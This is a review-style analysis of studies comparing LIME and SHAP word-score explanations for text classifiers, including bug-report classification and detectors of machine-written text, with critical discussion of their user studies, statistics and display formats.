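The best evidence for SHAP on text comes from a study of bug reports. Ledel and Herbold (2022) published their hypotheses and methods in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* before collecting any ratings. They then carried out the study with Schulte and published the results in 2024.

The classifier was seBERT, a version of BERT trained on texts about software. The researchers fine-tuned it to separate bugs from other issues, such as feature requests, questions and documentation tasks. They counted an issue as a bug if fixing it meant correcting what the source code does. Their data consisted of 3,090 issues, a tenth of those in each of 38 open-source projects. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time and had an F1 score of 0.85, considerably better than the debt classifier that Sutoyo and colleagues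 explained.

All three researchers rated the LIME and SHAP explanations for every issue. They had expected this to take each of them between 258 and 515 hours. For each issue, a rater saw the two explanations side by side, in random order and in the same style of display, and judged both in four categories. These are the categories and the results:

| Category | What earns a positive rating | Difference between the methods |
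|---|---|---|
| Related | The important words fit the prediction, given the definition of a bug | Very small |
| Unambiguous | No word has a mixed meaning, or every word appears in its correct sense | SHAP clearly higher |
| Contextual | The important words have a contextual relationship with each other | SHAP higher, by a smaller margin |
| Insightful | The explanation offers insight into how the model works | Very small |

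Three raters gave each explanation 1 point for every category that applied, 0 for a neutral verdict and −1 for every category that did not apply. The researchers added up the four categories and averaged the totals over the raters, giving each explanation a score from −4 to 4. The median score was 2.667 for SHAP and 2.000 for LIME. Both methods did well, and the gap is equivalent to two of the twelve verdicts on an explanation moving from neutral to positive.

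The p-value for the difference was below 0.001, but with more than 3,000 issues even a minor difference can produce a p-value that low. The effect size matters more, and the researchers describe it as small. They measured it with Cliff's delta, which compares every SHAP score with every LIME score and subtracts the share of pairs in which LIME scored higher from the share in which SHAP did. By the usual thresholds, a small effect is a difference of about 15 to 33 percentage points.

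The p-value also shows only that SHAP's lead is very unlikely to have come from a lucky draw of issues, not that three other raters would have agreed. SHAP's narrow lead for informativeness among Sutoyo and colleagues' ten experts does not settle whether other raters would agree.

### What the phrases added

One issue concerned a program in which a connection could change unexpectedly. LIME's four most important words were "it", "same", "create" and "connection". SHAP's four most important pieces were "one of them is", "the connection might change", "you try" and "same".

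LIME identified "connection", but the word alone could as easily come from a feature request as from a bug report. SHAP's phrase "The connection might change" describes unexpected behaviour, so a reader can see why a classifier might take it as a sign of a bug. The raters marked LIME negatively for ambiguity and context in this example, and found its explanation less insightful as a result. However, SHAP's list also includes "One of them is", which is no more informative than "it".

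Usually the missing context did not make LIME's explanations less insightful. Another issue, for example, was a request for better support for ZIP files. SHAP highlighted the whole passage describing the improvement. LIME picked out separate words, including "Better", "support", "useful", "when" and "cryptic". "Cryptic" was misleading because it described an error message, while the issue was about encryption. The raters were neutral about LIME's ambiguity and context, but they found both explanations insightful. From their experience of the task, they thought people could often fill in the context themselves.

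This explains how SHAP could do better than LIME in two categories and about the same in the other two. LIME's words were about as related to bugs as SHAP's, but a phrase includes some of a word's context, which rules out some of the meanings the word could have.

It is debatable whether this makes SHAP more *informative*, because being unambiguous is at least partly a matter of being clear, which is supposed to be LIME's strength. The study could be evidence that SHAP is clearer to people who know bug reports well. That would be consistent with the accessibility ratings in Sutoyo and colleagues' study, because those experts were judging what non-experts could follow.

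The study did not test the argument about completeness, because the raters never saw the full set of SHAP scores that adds up to the prediction. To match LIME's limit of ten words, the researchers showed only SHAP's ten most relevant groups. Ten groups can contain many more than ten words, so raters could see more of the issue highlighted with SHAP. Some of SHAP's advantage may come from this extra text, and highlighting a few neighbours of each LIME word might have had a similar effect.

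### How far the raters agreed

The raters often disagreed about individual explanations. The values of Cronbach's alpha, which measures the raters' consistency, were low compared with the usual minimum of 0.6 or 0.7. When the researchers correlated the scores of each pair of raters, only one pair reached a moderate correlation (0.30 to 0.49), and only for insightfulness. The other correlations were weak at best, and three could have been due to chance.

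The level of agreement between raters complicates the case for SHAP. SHAP had an advantage in context, where the raters agreed least, but almost none in insightfulness, where they agreed most.

Part of the disagreement came from how the raters understood their task. Two judged all ten highlighted pieces. The third treated the list as a ranking and ignored the rest if the first three pieces were enough to explain the prediction. The pieces near the bottom tend to be more random, so this rater gave higher marks, particularly for ambiguity and context. Clearer instructions might have removed this difference, but would not necessarily have made the raters agree on what counts as insight.

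The researchers argue that such differences matter less in a large sample. This is true of random disagreement, which blurs a difference between two methods but would not consistently favour one of them over thousands of issues. The researchers also repeated the analysis for each rater, and Ecosyste.ms' *Replication Kit*, a catalogue entry for the study's data and code, lists a separate analysis file for each. SHAP did better with two raters, while the third showed no difference between the methods. The overall result therefore depends on two people, despite the large number of issues they rated.

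Two of the raters also became more generous over the months of rating, one by about 0.3 points and the other by about 0.6. But they rated LIME and SHAP together for each issue, so a general drift cannot explain the gap.

### Raters who expected SHAP to win

A larger sample does not correct a bias that the raters share, which is a possible concern here because Ledel and Herbold had predicted that SHAP would score higher. They expected this because SHAP generalises LIME and suits deep neural networks, and because Lundberg and Lee had found that SHAP agreed better with human explanations. They also cited evidence that a deliberately deceptive classifier can fool LIME more easily than SHAP.

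Hiding the names of the methods would normally guard against such expectations. But the researchers acknowledge that raters could usually tell the methods apart, because SHAP's highlights often contained several words and LIME's never did. They had also planned to check whether viewing order mattered, but dropped the analysis because both explanations were on the screen and a rater could start with either.

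Showing the explanations together may also have widened the gap. A rater who sees "the connection might change" on one side of the screen may judge the single word "connection" on the other side more harshly than they would without the longer phrase beside it.

There is some evidence that the raters did not simply confirm their expectations. They had also predicted higher scores for correctly identified bugs than for correctly identified non-bugs, reasoning that bug reports contain recognisable signs, such as exceptions and complaints, while non-bugs lack these signs and so leave little to highlight. The raters could have favoured this hypothesis just as easily, but the scores for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.182). This makes deliberate or strong bias less likely, but a slight preference for the method they thought better would be enough to produce a small effect.

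### Which version of SHAP was it?

The researchers call their method Deep SHAP and attribute SHAP's success to that variant's ability to find sentence fragments, but they probably have the name wrong. The introduction to the SHAP software describes Deep SHAP as a fast approximation for neural networks that builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that traces differences from a reference input back through the network's layers. The description does not mention grouping words.

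Ledel and Herbold wrote in their plan that they would use Deep SHAP with an optimisation for language models, which adds "coalitional rules" to Shapley values and needs few runs of the classifier. Their footnote links to a separate passage about transformers in SHAP's introduction, which uses almost the same words. The sample code there doesn't specify an algorithm, and SHAP uses the partition explainer for text by default. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, an official example with a transformer that summarises articles, also names the partition explainer as its method.

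So the study very likely compared LIME with SHAP's partition explainer. The published analysis code does not show which explainer the study used, because the researchers used a separate program, xai-toolbox, for the rating process.

The size of the partition explainer's groups depends partly on how much computation the user allows. With a higher limit, the explainer might have split some of the highlighted phrases further and removed some of the context that the raters liked.

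The raters' preference is also better evidence for scoring phrases than for using Shapley values. LIME could score phrases too if each column of ones and zeros in its regression stood for a phrase instead of a single word. The researchers expect the gap to be smaller for types of data that have no special SHAP variant. Other researchers have since repeated the study with three classes of issue.

### Good explanations for wrong predictions

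The raters gave lower scores when the classifier was wrong, but most explanations of wrong predictions still had positive scores. About 20 per cent of the wrong predictions had explanations that scored above 3 out of 4.

The type of error made a large difference. False alarms were cases where the classifier labelled a non-bug as a bug. In a linear model of the scores, their explanations scored about 1.2 points higher than those for missed bugs, and only about a quarter of a point lower than those for correct predictions. The researchers suggest that bug reports contain clear signs of a bug, so an explanation for labelling one a non-bug looks unconvincing. But the model accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in scores, so these estimates are rough.

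It is also unclear whether the raters knew which predictions were wrong. Ledel and Herbold had planned to hide each issue's true label. The three researchers later wrote that the rating tool displayed it, but did not list this among their departures from the plan, so one of the two statements may be a mistake. If the raters did see the true labels, the high scores for wrong predictions are more striking, because the raters gave them despite knowing the predictions were wrong.

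An explanation can deserve a high score even when the prediction it explains is wrong. For example, a user might ask for a new feature and mention that the current version "throws an exception" without it. If that phrase led the classifier to label the request a bug, an accurate explanation should highlight the phrase, and a rater could reasonably call that explanation clear and insightful.

But an informative explanation should also help someone make a decision. A developer looking at an issue labelled as a bug has to decide whether to accept the label, and the quality of the explanation is a poor guide if explanations for false alarms look almost as good as those for correct labels.

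### Insight and information about the model

The raters judged whether an explanation *seemed* to offer insight into the classifier. The study did not test whether it actually did, for example with deletion and prediction tasks like those Böck and colleagues used for LIME.

Raters seem to have found an explanation insightful largely when the highlighted words made sense to them. Scores for "insightful" correlated most strongly with scores for "related", at 0.69 for LIME and 0.75 for SHAP. An explanation is related if its words fit the definition of a bug, so relatedness is a form of plausibility.

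Developers often learn least from plausible explanations. LIME's chart for Ribeiro and colleagues' atheism classifier was useful because it listed an absurd word, "Posting". An equally absurd word in an explanation of seBERT would get a low score for relatedness and perhaps for insight. But a program that highlighted words such as "crash" and "exception" without running the classifier might score well in all four categories.

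The ratings cannot fully support one of the researchers' main conclusions, that the classifier has robustly learned what a bug is. The classifier's accuracy makes this plausible, but the explanations support it only if they are faithful to the classifier, and the raters had no way to check that.

The near tie on insight may also depend on who the raters were. All three knew the definition of a bug and had read thousands of issues, so they could supply the context that LIME's separate words lacked. A newcomer without that background might gain more from SHAP's phrases than the raters did. That would be a reason to doubt Sutoyo and colleagues' advice to use LIME for a broad audience, but the study included no newcomers.

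## The case against giving users either one

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so ratings that favour LIME or SHAP are weaker evidence that either one helps. Sceptics will want to see users perform a task better with word scores than without them.

Forward simulation is the usual test of whether explanations show how a classifier works. If they do, people who have studied a few should get better at predicting the classifier's answers for new texts. When Schoenegger and colleagues ran this test with both methods, people who had seen LIME explanations got worse at predicting the answers, and people who had seen SHAP explanations did not clearly improve. LIME still got higher ratings for usefulness than SHAP.

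### Predicting a detector of machine-written text

The classifiers in the study were detectors, which judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A wrong verdict can do harm, for example when a university accuses a student of cheating, so there is a strong case for giving reasons with each verdict. Other researchers had already applied LIME and SHAP to such detectors without checking the quality of the explanations.

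Two of the three detectors are versions of RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT. One was trained on answers written by people and by ChatGPT, the other on the output of GPT-2, a much older language model. The third detector, DetectGPT, needs no training examples. It rewrites parts of a text at random and checks how a language model's probability for the text changes. All three classified the same 305 texts, which were 50-to-150-word answers to questions about finance, medicine and computer science. The ChatGPT detector was right 99 per cent of the time, the GPT-2 detector 92 per cent, and a cut-down, faster version of DetectGPT 74 per cent.

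The 36 participants were computer-science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one detector and one explanation method, so twelve people saw each method and four saw each pairing. Besides LIME and SHAP, the study included Anchor, which gives if-then rules, such as "if a text contains the word 'delve', the detector will call it machine-written in 70 per cent of cases".

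Participants went through four phases:

1. They read 18 texts together with the detector's verdict on each, but without explanations.
2. They read 18 new texts and predicted the detector's verdicts. The instructions asked for the detector's answer, not for their own opinion of who wrote the text.
3. They returned to the first 18 texts, this time with explanations, and rated each explanation.
4. They predicted the verdicts on the second 18 texts again.

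The main result is the change in accuracy between phases 2 and 4. Participants never saw explanations for the texts on which they had to predict the classifier's verdict, so the highlighting could not reveal the answers.

Lessons from an explanation of one text are hard to apply to another, so the researchers matched each text in the first set with one in the second that had a similar explanation. Even the matched explanations were not very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of matched LIME and SHAP explanations averaged 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the detector, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for random pairs.

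| | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Accuracy after explanations | 0.644 | 0.778 | 0.699 |
| p-value for the change | 0.006 | 0.551 | 1.000 |
| "I understand why the detector decided the way it did" | 3.60 | 3.06 | 2.57 |
| "I now better understand how the detector works" | 3.37 | 2.86 | 2.48 |
| The explanation will help me predict the detector | 3.31 | 2.84 | 2.51 |

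Schoenegger and colleagues report that LIME's users performed 13.12 per cent worse, relative to their starting accuracy. Their accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, a net loss of 21 correct predictions out of the 216 that the twelve participants made in each round. The p-value implies that about 37 predictions went from right to wrong and about 16 from wrong to right. Accuracy fell with every detector, by 11.1 points for the GPT-2 detector and DetectGPT and by 6.9 points for the ChatGPT detector.

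The ratings are on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral. The next phase tested the last statement, that the explanations would help participants predict the detector. Participants with LIME tended to agree with it, but their predictions then got worse. LIME's ratings were highest for the GPT-2 detector, at 4.00, 3.81 and 3.65. For that detector, participants' accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.569, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

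The researchers suggest that participants may have confused understanding machine-written text in general with understanding the detector. Someone who learns from a chart that ChatGPT often uses certain phrases may feel better informed about such text and report that they understand the detector better.

### SHAP's lead in the automated tests

The study also included tests without users. In the pointing game, the researchers combined sentences from human-written and machine-written texts into hybrid texts. An explanation scored a hit if its top word came from a sentence whose true class matched the detector's label for the whole text. To test consistency, they explained each text five times and measured how well the scores agreed. To test continuity, they had a language model replace a single token, kept only the variants that the detector classified the same way as the original, and compared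 the scores for the unchanged words.

The contrastivity test needed a pair of similar texts with different verdicts. To make one, the researchers cut tokens from the end of a text and had a language model write a new ending, cutting further back until the verdict flipped. Since the new ending caused the flip, its words should on average score higher for the new verdict than the words of the old ending or the shared beginning.

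| Test | LIME | SHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (share of hits) | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.565 |
| Consistency (agreement) | 0.136 | 0.695 | −0.167 |
| Continuity (agreement) | 0.394 | 0.596 | −0.139 |
| Contrastivity, new ending above old ending | 0.598 | 0.799 | 0.486 |
| Contrastivity, new ending above shared beginning | 0.587 | 0.774 | 0.498 |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. A fifth test deleted the ten highest-scoring words, and neither method beat random scores. Accuracy on texts that the detectors had classified correctly fell by 50.4 points for SHAP, 46.9 for LIME and 51.2 for random scores.

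LIME was at a disadvantage in all these tests. To match SHAP's running time, the researchers limited it to 1,000 altered copies of each text for the two RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT, instead of the default 5,000. More copies would have made its scores more consistent between runs. SHAP's lead also depended on the detector. For DetectGPT, the two methods practically tied in the pointing game, at 0.635 and 0.631, and LIME did better on continuity, at 0.265 against 0.081. DetectGPT can give different answers for the same text, so even a method with no randomness of its own will produce unstable explanations of it.

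These results offer one reason LIME might have done harm. If its top words were no better than random at locating the relevant sentences, participants who studied them carefully may have learned the wrong lessons. SHAP led LIME on every measure in the table, yet its users improved by only 2.3 percentage points, which suggests that an explanation can be relatively faithful and stable and still not help.

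### How much twelve people per method can show

The p-value of 0.006 for LIME comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that got better with the number that got worse. The test treats all 216 pairs of answers as independent, but each participant gave 18 of them, and someone who draws a wrong lesson from the explanations will probably apply it more than once. With the usual correction for clustered answers, a correlation of only 0.1 among the changes in one person's answers would raise the p-value above 0.05. The harm from LIME is therefore less certain than it looks, although the fall in accuracy with all three detectors is some further evidence for it.

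The study does not show that SHAP is useless either. By a rough calculation, the true change for SHAP could be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and allowing for clustering would widen that range. With the ChatGPT detector, accuracy rose from 0.778 to 0.847. SHAP also did best in the pointing game for this detector, so it may help when its explanations are accurate enough. But the group had only four people, so the rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.227).

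No group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the explanations from that of growing familiarity with the texts, but they consider the comparison between methods fair. The figures understate the harm LIME did to participants' predictions if practice helped, and overstate it if participants were getting tired.

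Different people saw each method. LIME showed ten words, while SHAP scored every word in the text. The researchers think this difference in length may partly explain the results, but their design cannot test the idea. For comparison, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an experiment with written explanations, had 1,277 people judge whether texts were AI-generated. It randomly assigned them to seven groups, one of which saw only the texts, and its statistical model accounted for repeated decisions by the same person.

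### Do word scores work better on easier texts?

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the results may also be poor because detecting machine-written text is unintuitive. A film review contains obvious words of praise or blame, whereas a detector may rely on slight differences in how often certain words or constructions occur. If that is the problem, word scores should help people predict a sentiment classifier's output.

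Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with an earlier version of the four-phase procedure. Their classifier, a neural network but not a transformer, labelled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Half the classifications they had to predict were wrong, so nobody could score well just by telling positive sentences from negative ones. In a second kind of test, participants saw a sentence with its classification and explanation, then predicted how the classifier would label it after some words were changed.

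Across both tests, LIME raised accuracy on the film reviews by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way (p = 0.834). It therefore showed no clear benefit on an easy task either, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. But LIME raised accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.014) on a table of personal data, where the classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants could evidently learn from LIME when the features were few and the same for every case.

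The ratings were again a poor indicator of whether an explanation helped. LIME received the highest average rating of the five methods for film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, but participants who rated an explanation highly were not detectably more likely to predict the classifier's output correctly.

In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, a classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the classifier's answer flipped to negative. LIME's explanation of the original sentence had included all three replaced words, but each had a score below 0.04, and the linear model's intercept was 0.91. A reader would conclude that the words hardly mattered. LIME had measured the effect of removing words, so its scores couldn't show what would happen if "devoid" replaced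 "human".

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues chose a task that is hard for people, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60 per cent of the time, while the study's BERT classifier was right about 90 per cent. In the training rounds, the 173 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, edited reviews to lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction, and watched its confidence and the highlighted words change as they typed. They saw no explanations in the test rounds.

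LIME did not help participants predict the classifier's output or edit texts to change it. Participants with LIME predicted the output correctly 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for a group without explanations. In the test rounds, they flipped 7.7 per cent of the classifications, compared with 12.4 per cent for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They did pay attention to LIME, since two thirds of their first word substitutions were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words.

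Another kind of word score did help with editing. The researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT on thousands of hotel reviews, then showed participants its word weights and the 20 strongest words for each class. These participants flipped 31.6 per cent of the classifications in the test rounds, although they were no better than the others at predicting them. A word has the same weight in the linear model for every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next, whereas LIME and SHAP scores apply only to the text being explained. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using explanations of single texts to teach people about a classifier than against word scores in general.

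LIME seemed to help in the counter-speech study by Böck and colleagues, but this may be because participants saw explanations for the same comments whose classification they had to predict. Hase and Bansal point out that such explanations can simply reveal the answer. A comment highlighted mostly in the colour for counter speech was probably classified as counter speech, and participants could see that without knowing anything about how the classifier works.

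Detecting machine-written text may also be more intuitive than it sounds. Participants in the detector study predicted about 73 per cent of the verdicts correctly before they saw any explanations. The ChatGPT detector made only three mistakes on the 305 texts, so anyone who could recognise ChatGPT's style could predict its verdicts well. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that these frequent users detect AI-generated text accurately. If some participants relied on their feeling for style, LIME's ten words may have distracted them from a method that worked. This is a guess, but it would explain why accuracy fell instead of staying level.

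### Users do not always like LIME

LIME's high usefulness ratings in these experiments depended partly on what it was compared with. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, showed 42 people four kinds of explanation for film reviews. LIME had the lowest average satisfaction rating, 2.55 out of 5, and only 2 of 39 people chose it as the explanation they trusted most. Twenty-seven chose words from a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per word for all reviews. The researchers thought people trusted these words because the words were more closely related to films.

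The user part of the study did not include SHAP, so the results do not show which of the two methods people prefer. The classifier was also not a transformer, and each participant rated the explanations for only one review. The researchers measured usefulness by how quickly participants could classify reviews themselves, with and without an explanation. LIME had a mixed effect on their speed, and speed alone does not show whether an explanation helped them judge correctly.

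In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), people without expertise rated the practical quality of LIME's explanations at −0.16, which is roughly neutral, and that of written explanations at 1.00. These ratings are also opinions, but they weaken the argument that LIME is at least popular with beginners.

### Deciding whether to believe a verdict

A defender of word scores could object that users seldom need to predict a detector's verdict. A lecturer, for example, already has the verdict and must decide whether to believe it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) takes this view of what explanations are for and reanalyses two earlier experiments in which people classified texts with help from an AI system.

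In the first experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words according to their LIME scores raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words LIME chose. In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation made a noticeable difference, with effects ranging from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

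Guo and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from explanations. A program computes the explanation from the text and the classifier's prediction, so it adds no information about the right answer. A perfect reasoner who had both would gain nothing from it. An explanation can help real people only by drawing their attention to things they would otherwise have missed, and people miss very little in a product review.

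The argument does not cover forward simulation, in which people try to learn about the classifier itself. A LIME chart summarizes hundreds or thousands of trials of the classifier, and nobody could work out their results from the text alone. Users' poor performance in forward simulation is therefore not inevitable in the same way. The chart contains the information, at least when the scores are faithful, but users do not seem to absorb it or cannot apply it to other texts.

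Evidence from outside text classification also supports the case against giving users explanations. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which people made decisions with the help of AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Advice for untrained users

Schoenegger and colleagues advise against building these combinations of detectors and explanation methods, in their current form, into systems for untrained users. They do consider the methods useful for exploring models and datasets, and recommend SHAP for this. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that few studies use explanations this way, to find out whether a detector recognises authorship or only the style of one dataset. Most work on detectors adds explanations to make them more transparent or to validate a model.

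The advice has better support for LIME than for SHAP. Some evidence suggests that LIME misled people, while SHAP only lacks evidence that it helped. When a tool may be used to accuse someone of cheating, a lack of evidence that an explanation helps is arguably reason enough to leave it out. The participants were computer-science students, and there is little reason to expect that people with less technical training would have done better.

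Developers can also try giving users other kinds of explanation. *NotAI.AI* (2026) presents a detector that shows which features of a text's style and readability pushed the verdict each way, and can turn them into a short written explanation. Two automatic judges rated at least 94.5 per cent of these explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence, but these ratings do not measure whether users make better decisions.

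The evidence for written explanations of a language model's answers is more direct. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people predict a model's answers to yes/no questions. Participants first saw the model's answer to a similar question, and their predictions improved when they were then shown the model's own written explanation of that answer. Language models acting as readers improved too, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such stand-ins can make predictions without using the explanation.

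The test was easier than the one for LIME and SHAP in an important way, because participants could see the explanation while they made their prediction, and the new question was a variation on the question it explained. The students in the detector study had to remember what they had learned from 18 explanations and apply it to texts that shared few words with the ones they had studied.

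## Whether people prefer the method or its display

Ten experts who looked at explanations of architecture debt, with each method shown in its own display, found LIME much clearer than SHAP. Three raters of bug explanations saw both methods in the same display and rated SHAP higher. Both results can be right if people respond to the display as well as to the scores the methods produce.

### Two studies with different designs

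Sutoyo and colleagues displayed each method's explanations roughly as its software does, with a bar chart for LIME and coloured text below an axis for SHAP. Ledel and Herbold used the same display for both methods, with a bar chart above the issue and the important words coloured red or blue in the text, depending on whether they counted towards "bug" or "non-bug". The highest-scoring piece of text had the strongest colour, and the others were proportionally paler.

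| | Sutoyo and colleagues | Ledel and Herbold |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's task | Find architecture debt | Separate bugs from other issues |
| Best F1 score | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LIME's display | Ranked bar chart and highlighted words | Bar chart and highlighted words |
| SHAP's display | Coloured text, with an axis from base value to prediction | Same as LIME's |
| Limit on SHAP's pieces | None mentioned | Ten, to match LIME |
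| Raters | Ten academics from outside the project | Three of the researchers |
| Questions | Eight goals, including accessibility | Four categories, none about ease of use |
| Higher overall | LIME | SHAP |

In the bug study, SHAP came out ahead in a shared display that was much closer to LIME's usual one than to SHAP's. The display had no base value and no axis leading up to the prediction.

The same people could produce both results. Suppose they rate an explanation 0.3 points higher if its scores come from SHAP, and 1 point higher if it appears in LIME's display. LIME then leads by 0.7 points when each method has its own display, but SHAP leads by 0.3 points when both appear in LIME's display.

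Two details of the architecture study fit this account. For the Camel issue about cyclic dependencies, both explanations gave weight to "decoupled" and "should move", so the experts were partly looking at the same words in two different charts. The expert who called SHAP's plot confusing but preferred its highlighted text to LIME's was judging the parts of the display separately, which suggests that the objection was not to the scores.

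But comparing the studies cannot prove that the display caused the reversal, because they differed in many other ways. The three raters had expected SHAP to win, and they judged thousands of explanations. They were also not asked whether a beginner could follow an explanation, the question on which LIME had its largest lead among the ten experts. The experts, too, put SHAP slightly ahead on informativeness, the goal closest to what the three raters were judging. The different questions alone might explain the whole disagreement.

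### Why a simpler chart might win

LIME's default chart takes less work to read than SHAP's text plot. It shows at most ten items, sorted by size, and has no base value to interpret. Its bars are next to one another, whereas a reader of the text plot has to compare shades of red and blue scattered over a passage.

Most of the evidence on these points comes from tables of measurements, not from text. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 46 people with a background in data science or a related field, most of whom had never used such explanations. Twenty-four participants saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts, all explaining a model that used five measurements to classify apartments in Boston as low, medium or high in price.

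The number of items in SHAP's charts bothered its users. One complained of "too many bars and numbers", and eight said that the charts confused them, although their scores had risen during the study. SHAP's charts showed how each measurement affected each of the three price classes, while LIME's showed only whether it counted for or against the predicted class. LIME's charts were therefore shorter, but they did not show which other class became more likely, which the researchers considered a shortcoming.

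Bars did not reliably prevent misreading. SHAP's charts adjusted their scale to the scores, so a measurement with a tiny effect could have a long bar, and participants took it for an important one. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for this reason. The shared display in the bug study had a similar weakness, because it always showed the strongest piece in full colour, however small its score.

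LIME's users had a different problem. The ranges that LIME gives for tabular measurements changed from one apartment to the next without explanation. One low-priced apartment might have a value between 0.26 and 0.36, and another a value below 0.26. The ranges still helped participants work out what a single measurement implied, whereas SHAP's users struggled to find a threshold for this. Neither the confusion nor the benefit applies to text.

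Despite the complaints, SHAP's users understood the charts at least as well as LIME's users did. They averaged 13.7 points on questions about how the measurements affected the classification, compared with 11.4 for LIME's users, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). SHAP's users scored significantly higher for an apartment that the model classified confidently (8.2 points against 5.4). For a less clear-cut apartment, their average fell to 5.6, about the same as the 6.0 for LIME's users.

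The two groups also predicted the model's answers about equally well at first. They then saw further explanations of apartments that the model had misclassified or that lay near the border between two classes, after which LIME's users had the higher average score (p = 0.029). But the difference in the number of correct predictions, 31 of 48 for LIME's users and 23 of 44 for SHAP's, was not significant. Both groups were predicting the same cases a second time, so practice may account for part of their improvement.

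More experience with machine learning went with higher scores among SHAP's users but lower scores among LIME's, apparently because the experienced LIME users answered too quickly. This fits the idea that LIME suits beginners. Users' confidence was a good guide to their performance with SHAP but not with LIME. People may stop reading an easy chart too soon, though these groups were small and the researchers had not set out to test this.

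### The same scores in different charts

A much larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of the display, again with tabular data. It recruited 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In the first part, 438 of them saw explanations of a loan classifier in one of six displays. The researchers kept the order of the features and the size of their contributions the same in every display, using SHAP's order by default, so the LIME group saw LIME's chart without LIME's own ranking.

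Participants answered questions about the classifier's decision, the most influential feature, and which features pushed towards approval or refusal. They averaged 41.2 points with LIME's display and 39.7 with SHAP's waterfall plot, which stacks the contributions as steps from the base value to the prediction. They averaged 38.7 with SHAP's force plot, which lines up the contributions along a single axis, much like the one above SHAP's text plot. They scored only 23 to 24 with the two displays that required them to infer the size of each effect.

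LIME's display was the best of the six, but its advantage over the waterfall plot was less than 4 per cent. The overall test was highly significant, but it covered all six displays, including two very weak ones, so it does not establish that LIME's display is better than SHAP's. The small gap suggests that a base value does not make a plot much harder to read, since both SHAP plots contain one and people read them almost as well as LIME's chart after a short tutorial. The gap may be larger for a long bug report than for a table with five features.

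Participants singled out the small bar chart of the classifier's probabilities in LIME's display as helpful. The chart is independent of LIME's scores, so anyone could add it to a SHAP explanation.

The choice of chart also affected trust. Average trust was 45.8 with SHAP's force plot and 52.0 with its waterfall plot, though both displayed the same scores. With LIME's chart, it was 50.2. Trust therefore differed more between the two SHAP plots than between the waterfall plot and LIME's chart.

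The classifier favoured men, and people who understood it better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), mainly because they noticed the bias. A clear explanation of a flawed classifier should lower people's trust in it, so the trust ratings from the ten experts, whose classifier made many mistakes, are hard to interpret. Kaufman and colleagues also found that people's sense of how well they understood the model correlated only weakly with their scores (0.33).

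### A good experience with nothing explained

In another study without text, people liked having no explanation best. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, built a model that used records of a consultancy's sales activity to forecast how many deals it would close each month. Sixty people each looked at ten forecasts. Twenty saw LIME explanations, 20 saw SHAP explanations, and 20 saw only the input and the forecast.

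| | LIME | SHAP | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with a "yes" for understanding (of 200) | 86 | 82 | 7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (0 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.60 | – |
| User experience (0 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.95 |

Both methods showed five features in order of importance, so neither a shorter list nor a clearer ranking can explain LIME's higher ratings. The format may have affected the ratings. LIME's scores appeared as red and green bars with cut-off values, while SHAP's appeared as dots in a type of plot that normally summarises many predictions at once. The explanations also differed in content. In the published example, the two methods shared only three of their five features, and LIME gave two of its features a negative effect, while SHAP gave all five of its features a positive one.

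The differences between LIME and SHAP may be due to chance. A standard calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.5 for satisfaction and 0.26 for experience. The researchers' test for understanding gave 0.867. In the experience ratings, only the difference between SHAP and no explanation is significant at the 5% level (p of about 0.025), and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

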